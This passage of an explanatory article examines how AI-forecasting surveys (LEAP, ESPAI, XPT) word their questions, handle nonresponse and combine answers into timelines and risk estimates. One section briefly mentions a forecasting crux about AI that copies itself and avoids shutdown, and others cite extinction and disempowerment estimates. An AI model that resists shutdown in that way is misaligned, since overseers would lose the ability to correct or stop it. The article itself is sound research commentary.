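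Bouchard first complained, four days after the release, about the scenarios and the omission of the words "best matching" from the summary of the results. Murphy agreed to restore those words but defended presenting the answers as probabilities. Bouchard then used an election to press the point about vote shares. If a forecaster predicts that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote, Biden's chance of winning the election might be 70% or 90%, but it is certainly not 55%.

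Bouchard failed to persuade FRI, but another forum writer took up the argument and succeeded. By 2 December FRI had changed the report and its own forum announcement. The new wording is that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

### Different beliefs, same answer

The corrected sentence is accurate, but it doesn't show what the experts believe about AI. The following example has two imaginary panelists, Ana and Ben, and only two possible outcomes, to keep the arithmetic short: progress by 2030 is either rapid or not.

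| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress is rapid | 20% | 10% |
| Share of the panel choosing "rapid" if it is | 80% | 90% |
| Share of the panel choosing "rapid" if it isn't | 10% | 16.7% |
| Share she or he expects on average | 24% | 24% |

If *p* is the chance of rapid progress, *a* the share who will choose "rapid" if it happens and *b* the share who will choose it if it doesn't, the expected share is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Ana's answer is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. Ben's is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.167, which is also 0.24. Ana thinks rapid progress is twice as likely as Ben does, but you can't tell this from their answers. FRI collected only the expected share, which many combinations of *p*, *a* and *b* can produce.

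It is reasonable to limit *a* and *b* by assuming that at least 70% of the panel would recognise rapid progress, and that at most 20% would see it where there was none. A panelist who answers 23% could then believe that the chance of rapid progress is anything from about 4% to about 33%. The low end is possible because, if a fifth of the panel will choose "rapid" regardless, a forecaster who thinks rapid progress nearly impossible still has to answer about 20%.

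All this assumes that panelists report the average share they expect, which is the best strategy if the penalty is the squared distance from the true share. Someone who takes the question literally might instead report the share she thinks most likely. For Ana that is 10%, because she thinks there is an 80% chance that progress won't be rapid, in which case she expects 10% of the panel to choose "rapid". 10% would also be her best answer if the penalty were the distance itself rather than its square. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey of five or six questions, including written explanations. That is about eight minutes per question, which is long compared with ESPAI but not long for reading three scenarios and working out which kind of average to give.

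Bouchard considered asking volcanologists in 2025 what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull, in Iceland, has erupted again. The true share will be close to 0% or 100%, because nobody will dispute whether it erupted. Bouchard concluded that an expert who thinks an eruption 51% likely should answer 100%, and one who thinks it 49% likely should answer 0%. That is correct if experts give the most likely share. If they give the expected share, they should answer 51% and 49%, the same as their probabilities, because the expected share equals *p* when *a* is 100% and *b* is 0%. Murphy's reading of vote shares as probabilities therefore holds when the future panel is sure to be unanimous and right. It fails for a question like "was progress rapid?", which FRI gave to a panel because people might disagree.

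### What can be said for the question

Murphy's main defence is that asking about the panel's verdict lets FRI reward accuracy, but he or she grants that some people find the method unintuitive and that others may care less about incentives. Murphy also says that most questions in LEAP's portfolio have outcomes anyone can check, and that some people at FRI find the scenario questions much less compelling than the rest.

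The need for a score is a good reason to ask about the panel, but the question doesn't have to be about vote share. FRI could have asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will choose "rapid" and scored that just as well. Ana expects a majority for "rapid" if progress is rapid and only a small minority otherwise, so she would answer 20%. Ben would answer 10%. The majority question separates Ana and Ben, whose vote-share answers were identical, because scattered errors by individual panelists rarely change which side has the majority. A mistake shared by most of the panel would still distort the answers.

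The portfolio argument is stronger, because Murphy and colleagues have other evidence that experts expect less than the company leaders do. The median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, while some of those leaders were predicting mass job losses. The median expert also gave only a 20% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. These figures support the general finding without the 23%, but readers still don't have the experts' probability of rapid progress by 2030.

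### How slow is "slow"?

Rewording the results didn't settle Bouchard's original, separate complaint that the lowest scenario should have been one in which progress more or less stops. In the slow scenario, the least ambitious of the three, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can also make a three-minute song that listeners judge as good as a major label's, and plan and book a family holiday. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people and with occasional help. Bouchard considers this close to AGI, if not AGI outright. Calling this much progress "slow" might lead respondents to raise their expectations.

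Benjamin Tereick, who disclosed having recommended a major grant to FRI, replied that a panelist who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes can still choose it as the best match. FRI also told respondents to pick whichever scenario fitted their views overall. Tereick added that the experts gave "slow" only 28%, which suggests that most of them did not find it wildly wrong as a minimum. Bouchard answered that you can't tell from one version of a question whether its wording biased people, because nobody knows how they would have answered another version. His reply is fair, given how much changing "tasks" to "occupations" affected the answers in ESPAI.

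People also disagree about how much progress the scenario would require. Murphy reported that some thought it had already come true by 2025, which another participant in the discussion found hard to believe. The software item, at least, looks less ambitious than it did. As the Forecasting Research Institute notes, the evaluation group METR found in May 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take human experts about three hours.

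Tereick is right that the slow category covers every disappointing outcome, but this makes the 28% hard to interpret, since it includes both a near standstill and a world with dishwasher-loading robots. Murphy and colleagues summarized the slow scenario as progress levelling off close to current capabilities, with few improvements, which is only part of what a panelist could have meant by choosing it.

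These difficulties matter beyond the first wave because FRI still uses the scenarios. In the ninth wave, from May and June 2026, the organisers asked panelists to assume a given scenario and estimate the risk of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the risk of such an event by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Combining these into one overall risk requires the probability of each scenario, which the first wave's vote shares don't measure. The rapid scenario adds 0.4 percentage points to the total if its probability is 4%, but 3.3 points if its probability is 33%.

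### Dates for AGI

In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, LEAP used the majority form for its AGI question, asking whether more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this an 80% chance. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, who put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier.

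Consider one forecaster who holds exactly the experts' median views. To get her overall chance for any year, multiply the conditional chance by 80%.

| By the end of | Chance, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Her overall chance reaches 50% when her conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% she gives for 2050 and the 75% she gives for 2065, so if her curve is roughly straight over those years, the date is about 2057 or 2058. The delay grows quickly for people who are less sure that the event will happen at all. If she gave the event a 60% chance instead of 80%, her conditional chance would have to reach about 83%, which happens after 2065. If she gave it less than 50%, her overall chance would not reach 50% before 2100.

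However, we can't conclude that LEAP's experts expect AGI in 2057, because the 80% and the 2050 may be different people's answers. Two imaginary panels of three experts show how much this can matter.

| | Panel agrees before 2100 | By 2050, if it does | By 2050, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel 1** | | | |
| Forecaster A | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Forecaster B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Forecaster C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
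| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| **Panel 2** | | | |
| Forecaster D | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| Forecaster E | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Forecaster F | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Both panels have the same two medians as LEAP, but the median overall chance by 2050 is 20% on one and 50% on the other, rather than 40%. FRI could find the real figure by multiplying each respondent's two answers before taking the median. From the published medians, outsiders can tell only that the experts' median overall date is 2050 or later, possibly decades later, because nobody's overall 50% date can be earlier than their conditional one.

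Even a correctly combined date would be for the panel's agreement that AGI has arrived, which may differ from the date it arrives. A forecaster who thinks experts will need three years to accept that AGI has arrived should add three years to the date she expects it. She also has to guess how strictly future panelists will apply the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI by comparison with a 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote to the same announcement described a system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A panel that had this harder standard in mind would agree later.

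The published highlights of the next two waves included no new AGI date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth wave, from June and July 2026, which covered benefits such as longer lives and economic growth, again under the slow and rapid scenarios.

The ninth wave included another two-part question that can be misread in the same way. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. A single forecaster with both beliefs would give such an event a 31% chance by 2035, making it less likely than not.

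## Who answers, and what the margin of error measures

Grace and colleagues draw a shaded band around their averaged forecast for HLMI and label it a 95% confidence interval. The band estimates how much the average would have moved if a different set of researchers from the same population had answered. Readers can easily mistake it for the period in which HLMI will probably arrive, or for the range of opinion among AI researchers.

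Statisticians call that movement sampling error. Forecasts also spread out because researchers disagree with one another and because each researcher is unsure of her own answer. A survey can have a lot of disagreement or personal uncertainty and almost no sampling error.

### Same mean, different groups

Suppose every member of one panel gives HLMI by 2050 a 50% chance, while on another panel half the members are certain that it will exist by then and half are certain that it won't. Both means are 50%, and neither has any sampling error because every member answered. The same mean can therefore come from shared uncertainty or from disagreement among people who are certain.

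A short piece of algebra separates the two. If person *i* gives the event a probability *p*ᵢ, then *p*ᵢ(1−*p*ᵢ), her expected Brier score, measures how unsure she is. It is zero at 0% and 100% and largest, at 0.25, when she says 50%. Write *p̄* for the group's mean. Then

*p̄*(1−*p̄*) = mean of *p*ᵢ(1−*p*ᵢ) + variance of *p*ᵢ.

This holds because the mean of *p*ᵢ(1−*p*ᵢ) is *p̄* minus the mean of the squares *p*ᵢ², and the variance of *p*ᵢ is the mean of the squares minus *p̄*². Adding them cancels the squares and leaves *p̄* − *p̄*².

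| Panel | Mean | Total, *p̄*(1−*p̄*) | Members' own uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All say 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half say 20%, half 80% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Half say 0%, half 100% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

A published mean determines only the total. To split the total into its two terms, a reader needs the individual answers, or at least their standard deviation. The identity doesn't include the number of respondents, so recruiting more people improves the estimates of both terms but doesn't make either one smaller.

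### Why the 2023 band is narrower

The sampling error of a mean is roughly the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of the number of answers. For HLMI, AI Impacts had 461 usable answers in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023, or 3.7 times as many. The square root of 3.7 is about 1.9, so the band should be about half as wide in 2023 even if researchers disagreed as much as before. Grace and colleagues say in the caption that the band narrowed because there were more answers, and that the respondents' predictions did not converge.

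Elsewhere in the same paper, a chart of milestones has bars that run from the year the averaged forecast reaches 25% to the year it reaches 75%. The length of these bars, which look like error bars, reflects both the respondents' own uncertainty and their disagreement with each other. Surveying ten times as many people would therefore leave the bars about the same length.

The identity also limits the margin of error. Its other term is never negative, so the variance of the answers can't exceed *p̄*(1−*p̄*). For the "extremely bad" outcome of HLMI, the 2023 mean was 9% across 2,704 answers, so the variance is at most 0.082 and the standard error at most about 0.55 percentage points. This makes the usual 95% margin no more than 1.1 points either way. The average is estimated precisely, but the margin gives almost no information about any particular researcher's answer, since 42% of respondents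 gave less than 5% and 38% gave 10% or more.

The calculation treats the people who answered as a random draw from the people AI Impacts invited. They were not quite that.

### From 21,800 names to 2,778 answers

For the 2023 round, the organisers collected about 21,800 names from the publications of six venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 1,607 failed, leaving 18,459 that worked. The survey was opened by 3,270 people, and 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. Of those who started, 95% finished, compared with 73% in 2022.

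AI Impacts defends the 15% response rate as typical or better for a survey of this size. A 2003 analysis by Hamilton found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys, but an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 had 53% more respondents than ESPAI but a response rate of 4%. A conventional margin of error doesn't account for people who didn't respond, so if opinions varied as much in both surveys, the larger one would have a margin about a fifth narrower even though a far smaller share of the people it approached answered.

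Participation has since fallen. Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 responses (10%) for the December 2024 round. The organisers then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 responses.

### The checks for bias

A low response rate does not bias the results if the people who answer think like the people who don't. The organisers took several steps to bring this about. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that worried researchers would have no special reason to open it. The organisers also tested payment, which gives researchers a reason to take part that does not depend on their views about extinction. They offered $50 to one group and nothing to another, each made up of 5% of the addresses. The paid group answered at a substantially higher rate, and the organisers then offered $50 to everyone.

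They then looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations answered at 69% of the base rate, and people with undergraduate degrees from Asia answered at 84% of it.

These differences matter only where the groups also hold different opinions. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about one in ten of either sample. Restoring the missing women would change their share by about three percentage points, so even if their average answer were 10 points lower than the men's, the overall mean would move by 0.3 points. Industry and academic researchers both had a median of 5% on the direct questions about extinction. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years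 earlier than the others and had a median of 10% on extinction, so a sample with its full share of them would show earlier dates and more concern about extinction.

Grace's best evidence that worried researchers were not overrepresented comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If worried researchers had raised the survey's result, this group's median should be lower than the overall one. AI Impacts found that both medians were 5% for extinction or a similar disaster. Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%.

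A table in the paper shows a much bigger divide, but readers should not rely on it. In the table, 71% of people who had thought a lot gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of those who had thought little. Applied to the group sizes printed beside them, those percentages come to about 1,000 people. Only about 1,030 respondents in the whole survey gave 10% or more, which would leave almost none among the several hundred who had thought "a moderate amount".

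### What the checks leave open

An outsider can look up a non-respondent's gender, employer and citations, but not their views on extinction, which are the variable in question. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a forum post announcing the results, a reader called lilly argued that many AI researchers don't seem concerned about AI's risks, may never have opened the survey for that reason, and would have answered differently.

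The 5% median among respondents who had thought little about the question shows that enthusiasts for AI safety did not push the survey's median up, but it can't show that uninterested people who took the survey resemble those who didn't respond.

In 2023, 58% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least 5%. If researchers with that view were 1.4 times as likely to answer as everyone else, they would make up just under half of the people invited, and the true median would be below 5%. In the discussion of the AI Impacts post, another reader argued that a threefold difference in response rates was implausibly large, given how vague the survey's description was, and that even a twofold difference would be surprising. That seems right, but a much smaller difference could be enough to move the median below 5%. The measured gaps in response rates for women and for people in industry are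 both larger than 1.4 to 1.

But few people seem to refuse because of their opinions. Grace knows of a few cases, and mentions a tiny informal poll which suggested that such refusals could account for about 10% of non-respondents, a figure she thinks unlikely. If all of those people would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, 53% of the invited researchers would still give at least 5%, and the median would still be 5%. Even with the twofold difference, about 41% would give at least 5%. So readers can be fairly confident that a large minority of AI researchers see a real chance of disaster, but less confident that the median is 5% rather than 3%.

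A 2019 survey supports the caution. Baobao Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at two of the same conferences, and 524 took part, a response rate of 20%. According to Grace and colleagues, the survey's median probability for the "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. The median was 5% in both the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI rounds.

Some researchers are also missing because they were never invited. ESPAI invites authors from academic venues, where companies at the frontier of AI now publish less. Portfolio reports that the organisers think these companies' researchers are probably under-represented in the latest round. Interviewing such researchers directly also produces a selective sample. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published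 in 2026 with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two of the interviewees, Geoffrey Irving and Neel Nanda, put the chance of human extinction at about one half and no less than 10%, respectively. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented and that most of those who agreed had something to say.

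### Who counts as an expert

Even if everyone invited took part, the results could still depend on who was invited. In the XPT, several kinds of informed people all estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| XPT group | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
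| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The intervals come from bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a simulated panel from the recorded answers and measuring how much the median changes. They are wide because the groups were small, with only 15 people in the last one. Surveying ten times as many AI experts would make their interval about a third as wide, but readers would still have to decide whether to rely on the experts or the superforecasters.

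Each group is qualified in a different way. AI experts know the technology, superforecasters have a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and general existential-risk experts have spent the most time on the question itself. But people who think extinction very unlikely rarely make a career of studying it, so the general experts are probably in the group partly because they were already concerned about it.

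This kind of selection is clearer in a February 2026 survey of attendees at a summit on existential security, where leading figures in AI safety meet. The organisers warned that the sample probably leans toward people who already think these risks deserve dedicated attention. Among the 59 respondents who allowed their answers to be published, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. These figures are not directly comparable with the XPT's because the question covered any cause and included disempowerment. One respondent put extinction alone below 10%.

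The published standard deviation was 24 percentage points, which is enough to apply the identity. Of the total variance of 0.225, about 0.166 comes from the leaders' own uncertainty and 0.059, or about a quarter, from disagreement among them. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The standard error of the mean is about three points, but it would matter only if these 59 people were a random sample of a larger group.

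They agreed much more closely on timing. Their median date for a 50% chance that machines could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people was 2033, and nobody gave a date later than 2045. The closest ESPAI milestone, full automation of labor, had a 50% date of 2116 in the 2023 survey. Some of that gap must come from the difference between 90% of jobs and all of them, and some from the two years between the surveys. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in who took part in each survey.

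Close agreement within a group can reflect how the group was formed more than evidence about the question. In an extreme case, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the ESPAI extinction question. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among the human researchers. The models were probably trained on much of the same text, possibly including earlier surveys, so adding another 241 would make the average more precise without adding evidence about the risk.

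No group is consistently more sceptical than the others. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026, LEAP's median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2037. People can evidently give low estimates of extinction risk without expecting AI to progress slowly.

### Why informed groups stay apart

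In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested whether discussion could close the gap. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. FRI's summary of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes 22 participants, 11 sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism community.

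At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. After eight weeks of reading, online debate and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

The variance identity measures disagreement in percentage points, and on that scale the sceptical figure of 0.12% and the concerned figure of 20% are about as far apart as 40% and 60%. But the odds at 20% are about 200 times the odds at 0.12%, while the odds at 60% are a little more than twice the odds at 40%.

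FRI had recruited people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how common such disagreement is. The useful result is that the gap remained after the median sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Each group could also summarise the other's arguments well, so inattention is an unlikely cause of the disagreement.

Different expectations for the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI estimated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points.

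The groups also agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being. They differed enormously on speed. The median concerned participant said AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

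The two groups reached these dates from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. It also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted as a guide to the future.

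A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this last difference might not be one of temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with the historical record needs a longer argument to explain why the past pattern will not hold. Another reader accepted this explanation but thought it did not help the concerned group's case, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and this one had not persuaded people whom the institute had chosen largely for their forecasting records. The sceptics could reply that they had said real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would persuade them. For both groups, one highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds.

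## How many answers become one curve

Grace and colleagues produced the curve behind ESPAI's "50% by 2047" in two steps. They fitted a curve to each respondent's three answers, then took the mean of all the curves at every year. Respondents never see the resulting curve or choose how it is made, and other analysts could reasonably have done both steps differently. In December 2024 AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 answers by Tom Adamczewski, who varied these choices to see how much the result depends on them.

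### From three points to a curve

The organisers first removed about 1,360 of the 17,793 answers that 2,752 people gave about milestones, mostly because the answers were incomplete or gave lower probabilities for later dates. They also corrected some answers, for example by recording 10 when someone typed "2033" instead of a number of years.

The organisers could not average the remaining answers directly, because half of the respondents had given probabilities and the other half had given years. Someone who expected even odds of HLMI in 20 years, for example, had not given a probability for 2063, as people in the other half had. A fitted curve gives a probability for every year, so the organisers can average across both halves. They also need curves to compare survey rounds, because "within 20 years" meant 2042 in one round and 2043 in the next, and to compare HLMI with FAOL, because the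 last date in the FAOL question was 50 years away instead of 40. That mismatch began as a mistake in an earlier round, and Grace and colleagues kept it for consistency.

For each person the organisers used a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. If *t* is the number of years since the survey, the chance that the event happens in a short interval around *t* is proportional to

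*t*ᵏ⁻¹ e^(−*t*/*θ*),

and the cumulative curve adds these chances up from zero. The scale, *θ*, stretches the whole curve along the time axis without altering its form. The shape, *k*, settles the ratios between the waiting times for 10%, 50% and 90%.

Suppose a respondent gives the median answers for HLMI: 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 50. A gamma curve with *k* of about 1.5 passes through the first two points and reaches 90% after about 53 years, close to her answer. If she had instead answered 150 years for the 90% point, the curve through her first two points would still reach 90% after about 53 years, because two points fix both *k* and *θ*. A curve through her last two points would reach 10% after about four months instead of five years. No gamma curve passes through all three points, so the analyst has to decide which errors to accept.

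### Squared error and log loss

Grace and colleagues chose the curve with the smallest squared error. The squared error is the sum of (*p*ᵢ − *p̂*ᵢ)² over the three points, where *p*ᵢ is a probability from the respondent's answers and *p̂*ᵢ is the height of the fitted curve at the same year. This treats a miss of ten percentage points the same wherever it occurs on the curve.

In one case that Adamczewski found, a respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. That reduced the chance of the event taking longer from one in ten to one in 5,000. Adamczewski puts the change in the odds at a factor of 777, which is enough to raise a 50% probability to more than 99.8%.

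A curve can't rise above 100%, so overshooting a 90% answer adds at most 0.1², or 0.01, to the squared error. It can't fall below 0% either, so undershooting a 10% answer also adds at most 0.01. A miss at the 50% point can add as much as 0.25. The curve with the least total error is therefore sometimes one that passes through two points and is far from the third. When that happened in Adamczewski's examples, the missed point was always the 10% or the 90% one.

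He recommends log loss instead, which is

−Σ[*p*ᵢ ln *p̂*ᵢ + (1−*p*ᵢ) ln(1−*p̂*ᵢ)].

At any single point this is smallest when the curve matches the answer, so a miss costs the excess over that minimum.

| Respondent's answer | Fitted curve | Squared error | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 90% | 99.98% | 0.010 | 0.527 |

Squared error is the same for the two misses, while log loss is about 26 times larger for the second. Log loss also grows without limit as the curve approaches 100%, so the fitted curve can't come very close to 100% where an expert answered 90%. Adamczewski informally estimated that squared error gave extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined, and found that log loss removed the worst of them. Most of the other fits were nearly the same with both methods.

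### Better fits, same total

Adamczewski then replaced the gamma distribution with what he calls flexible distributions, which use interpolation to pass exactly through all three points. He also tried other standard families, such as the Weibull, with both measures of error. None of these changes moved the aggregate curve much, though he is highly confident that the flexible distributions are an improvement.

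The small effect surprised him, and he says he still doesn't fully understand it. Most of the gamma fits were acceptable, which must be a large part of the reason. It probably also helps that a curve can be at most ten points too high at the 90% point. If 15% of the curves overshot by the full ten points in the same year, the mean for that year would rise by only 1.5 points, and the actual misses fall in different years and go in both directions.

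A curve that passes through a respondent's points doesn't show what she believes beyond them, and this matters a good deal for FAOL. Among people asked for probabilities, the median answer rose only from 2% within 20 years to 10% within 50. A gamma curve through those two points reaches 50% after about 158 years, in 2181. The last year these people were asked about was 2073, so the curve's values for the following century come from the formula.

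A gamma curve, like any ordinary probability distribution over years, also has to reach 100% eventually, so it can't represent someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that machines will never do every job.

### Mean, median and odds

The organisers can read each respondent's probability for a given year from their curve and then combine the probabilities. If three respondents put the probability of HLMI by 2040 at 2%, 10% and 90%, the mean, also called a linear pool, is 34% and the median is 10%.

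The geometric mean of odds replaces each probability *p* with its odds, *p*/(1−*p*), so the three answers become 1/49, 1/9 and 9. Their product is 1/49, and the cube root of that is about 0.273. Converting this back to a probability gives 0.273/1.273, or 21%.

The methods differ most in how they treat extreme answers.

| Three answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10%, 90% | 34% | 10% | 21% |
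| 0.02%, 10%, 90% | 33% | 10% | 6% |
| 2%, 10%, 99% | 37% | 10% | 38% |

In the second row the most sceptical respondent thinks HLMI a hundred times less likely than before. The mean hardly registers this, the median doesn't change at all, and the geometric mean of odds falls by almost three quarters. That is the right reaction if she has good grounds for 0.02%, and a bad one if she simply typed a very small number. Adamczewski finds the method appealing in theory but advisable only if extreme forecasts deserve to be taken at face value. (Whether to extremize an average, pushing it further from 50%, is a separate decision that depends on how much evidence the experts share.)

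### Zeros, ones and "never"

The geometric mean of odds doesn't work for ESPAI. A 0% answer has odds of zero, so one such answer makes the product zero, whatever the other thousand people answered. A 100% answer has infinite odds and makes the result 100%. If the data contain both, the result is undefined.

The 2023 data contain many answers of 0% and 100%. At least half of the people asked about the chance of FAOL within ten years answered 0%, and more than a quarter of those asked about machines replacing retail salespeople by 2073 answered 100%. The fitted curves add more zeros and ones, because in nearly every year many of them are too close to 0 or 1 for a computer to distinguish from certainty. Computers can store a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ but round 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1, so rounding affects extremely high probabilities more than equally extreme low ones.

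A reader of *Experts’ AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post about the reanalysis, suggested that people who write 0% for human extinction may just mean a very low probability. But the reader concluded that people who write 100% for full automation were overconfident, because it would be strange to write 100% and mean 90%.

One repair is to winsorize the answers, which means replacing anything beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. The result then depends heavily on the limit. If one respondent says 50% and another says 0%, the geometric mean of odds is about 9% when the analyst replaces the zero with 1%, 3% when she uses 0.1%, and 1% when she uses 0.01%. Adamczewski rejects the technique for headline figures for this reason, but he did use it to examine the ordinary mean. On the ESPAI data, the mean behaves roughly like a geometric mean of odds that treats every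 answer below 10% as 10% and every answer above 90% as 90%. He thinks this discounts extreme answers far too much, given that half of the respondents had to name the years in which the probability would reach exactly 10% and 90%.

Another method is to pick a probability and average the years in which people's curves reach it, but the mean gives absurd results. For a 50% chance of FAOL, the mean answer was about 784,000 years and the median was 70. With "never" recorded as 100 million years, three such answers among roughly 390 people would be enough to produce that mean. Recording "never" as one million years would have given a mean of roughly 8,000.

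Even without answers of "never", a few large answers dominate the mean, because nobody can answer less than zero years and there is no upper limit. The mean time to a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, although at least 85% of respondents said 50 years or less.

Averaging probabilities limits the influence of very distant dates. Someone who doesn't expect the milestone for a thousand years and someone who doesn't expect it for a hundred million both contribute 0% to the mean for 2050. So Grace and colleagues found that their results barely changed with the number they substituted for "never".

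### Why the mean and median curves cross

This left Adamczewski with two usable methods, the mean and the median of probabilities. He compared them for HLMI, FAOL and the four occupations in the survey. In each case, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it.

An example with ten imaginary respondents shows why. For an early year, nine say 1% and one says 91%, so the median is 1% and the mean is 10%. For a much later year, nine say 99% and one says 9%, so the median is 99% and the mean is 90%. In both years, the outlier pulls the mean toward 50% but doesn't change the median. The median curve is therefore steeper than the mean curve, which makes the group look surer of when the event will happen.

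The answers on FAOL are an extreme case. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the fitted curves give very low probabilities and a minority give high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the curves form two big clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. Most people are almost certain that FAOL will have happened by 2500, but enough doubt it to keep the mean well below the median. The answers on HLMI are also skewed, but they never split into two clusters.

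The median is a poor summary when respondents split into two camps. If 51 of 100 people say 2% and 49 say 98%, the median is 2%. If two people switch from 2% to 98%, the median jumps to 98%. The mean moves only from 49% to 51%, but no one gave an answer near 50%.

Adamczewski chose the median because it gives the same curve whether the analyst takes the median of probabilities at each year or the median of years at each probability. He thinks this is probably a theorem but hadn't looked for a proof. It holds for an odd number of steadily rising curves, because most of the curves are at 50% or higher in 2073 exactly when most of them have reached 50% by 2073, and the same is true for any other year and probability. With an even number, the median averages two middle values and the results can differ slightly, but this hardly matters with more than a thousand respondents. This consistency doesn't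 make the median a more accurate forecast. He rates his confidence that the median improves on the mean as "very low", even though choosing one over the other changes the numbers a lot.

### Merging the two milestones

His other large change was to combine the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast. He treats them as two wordings of one question and gives each equal weight. The table compares his curve with the original ones. Its third row is a rough estimate, interpolated from the published points, of what combining the answers would do without the switch to the median.

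| Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean (original) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean (original) | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Merged, mean (estimate) | about 2036 | 2070s | well after 2110 |
| Merged, median (Adamczewski) | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

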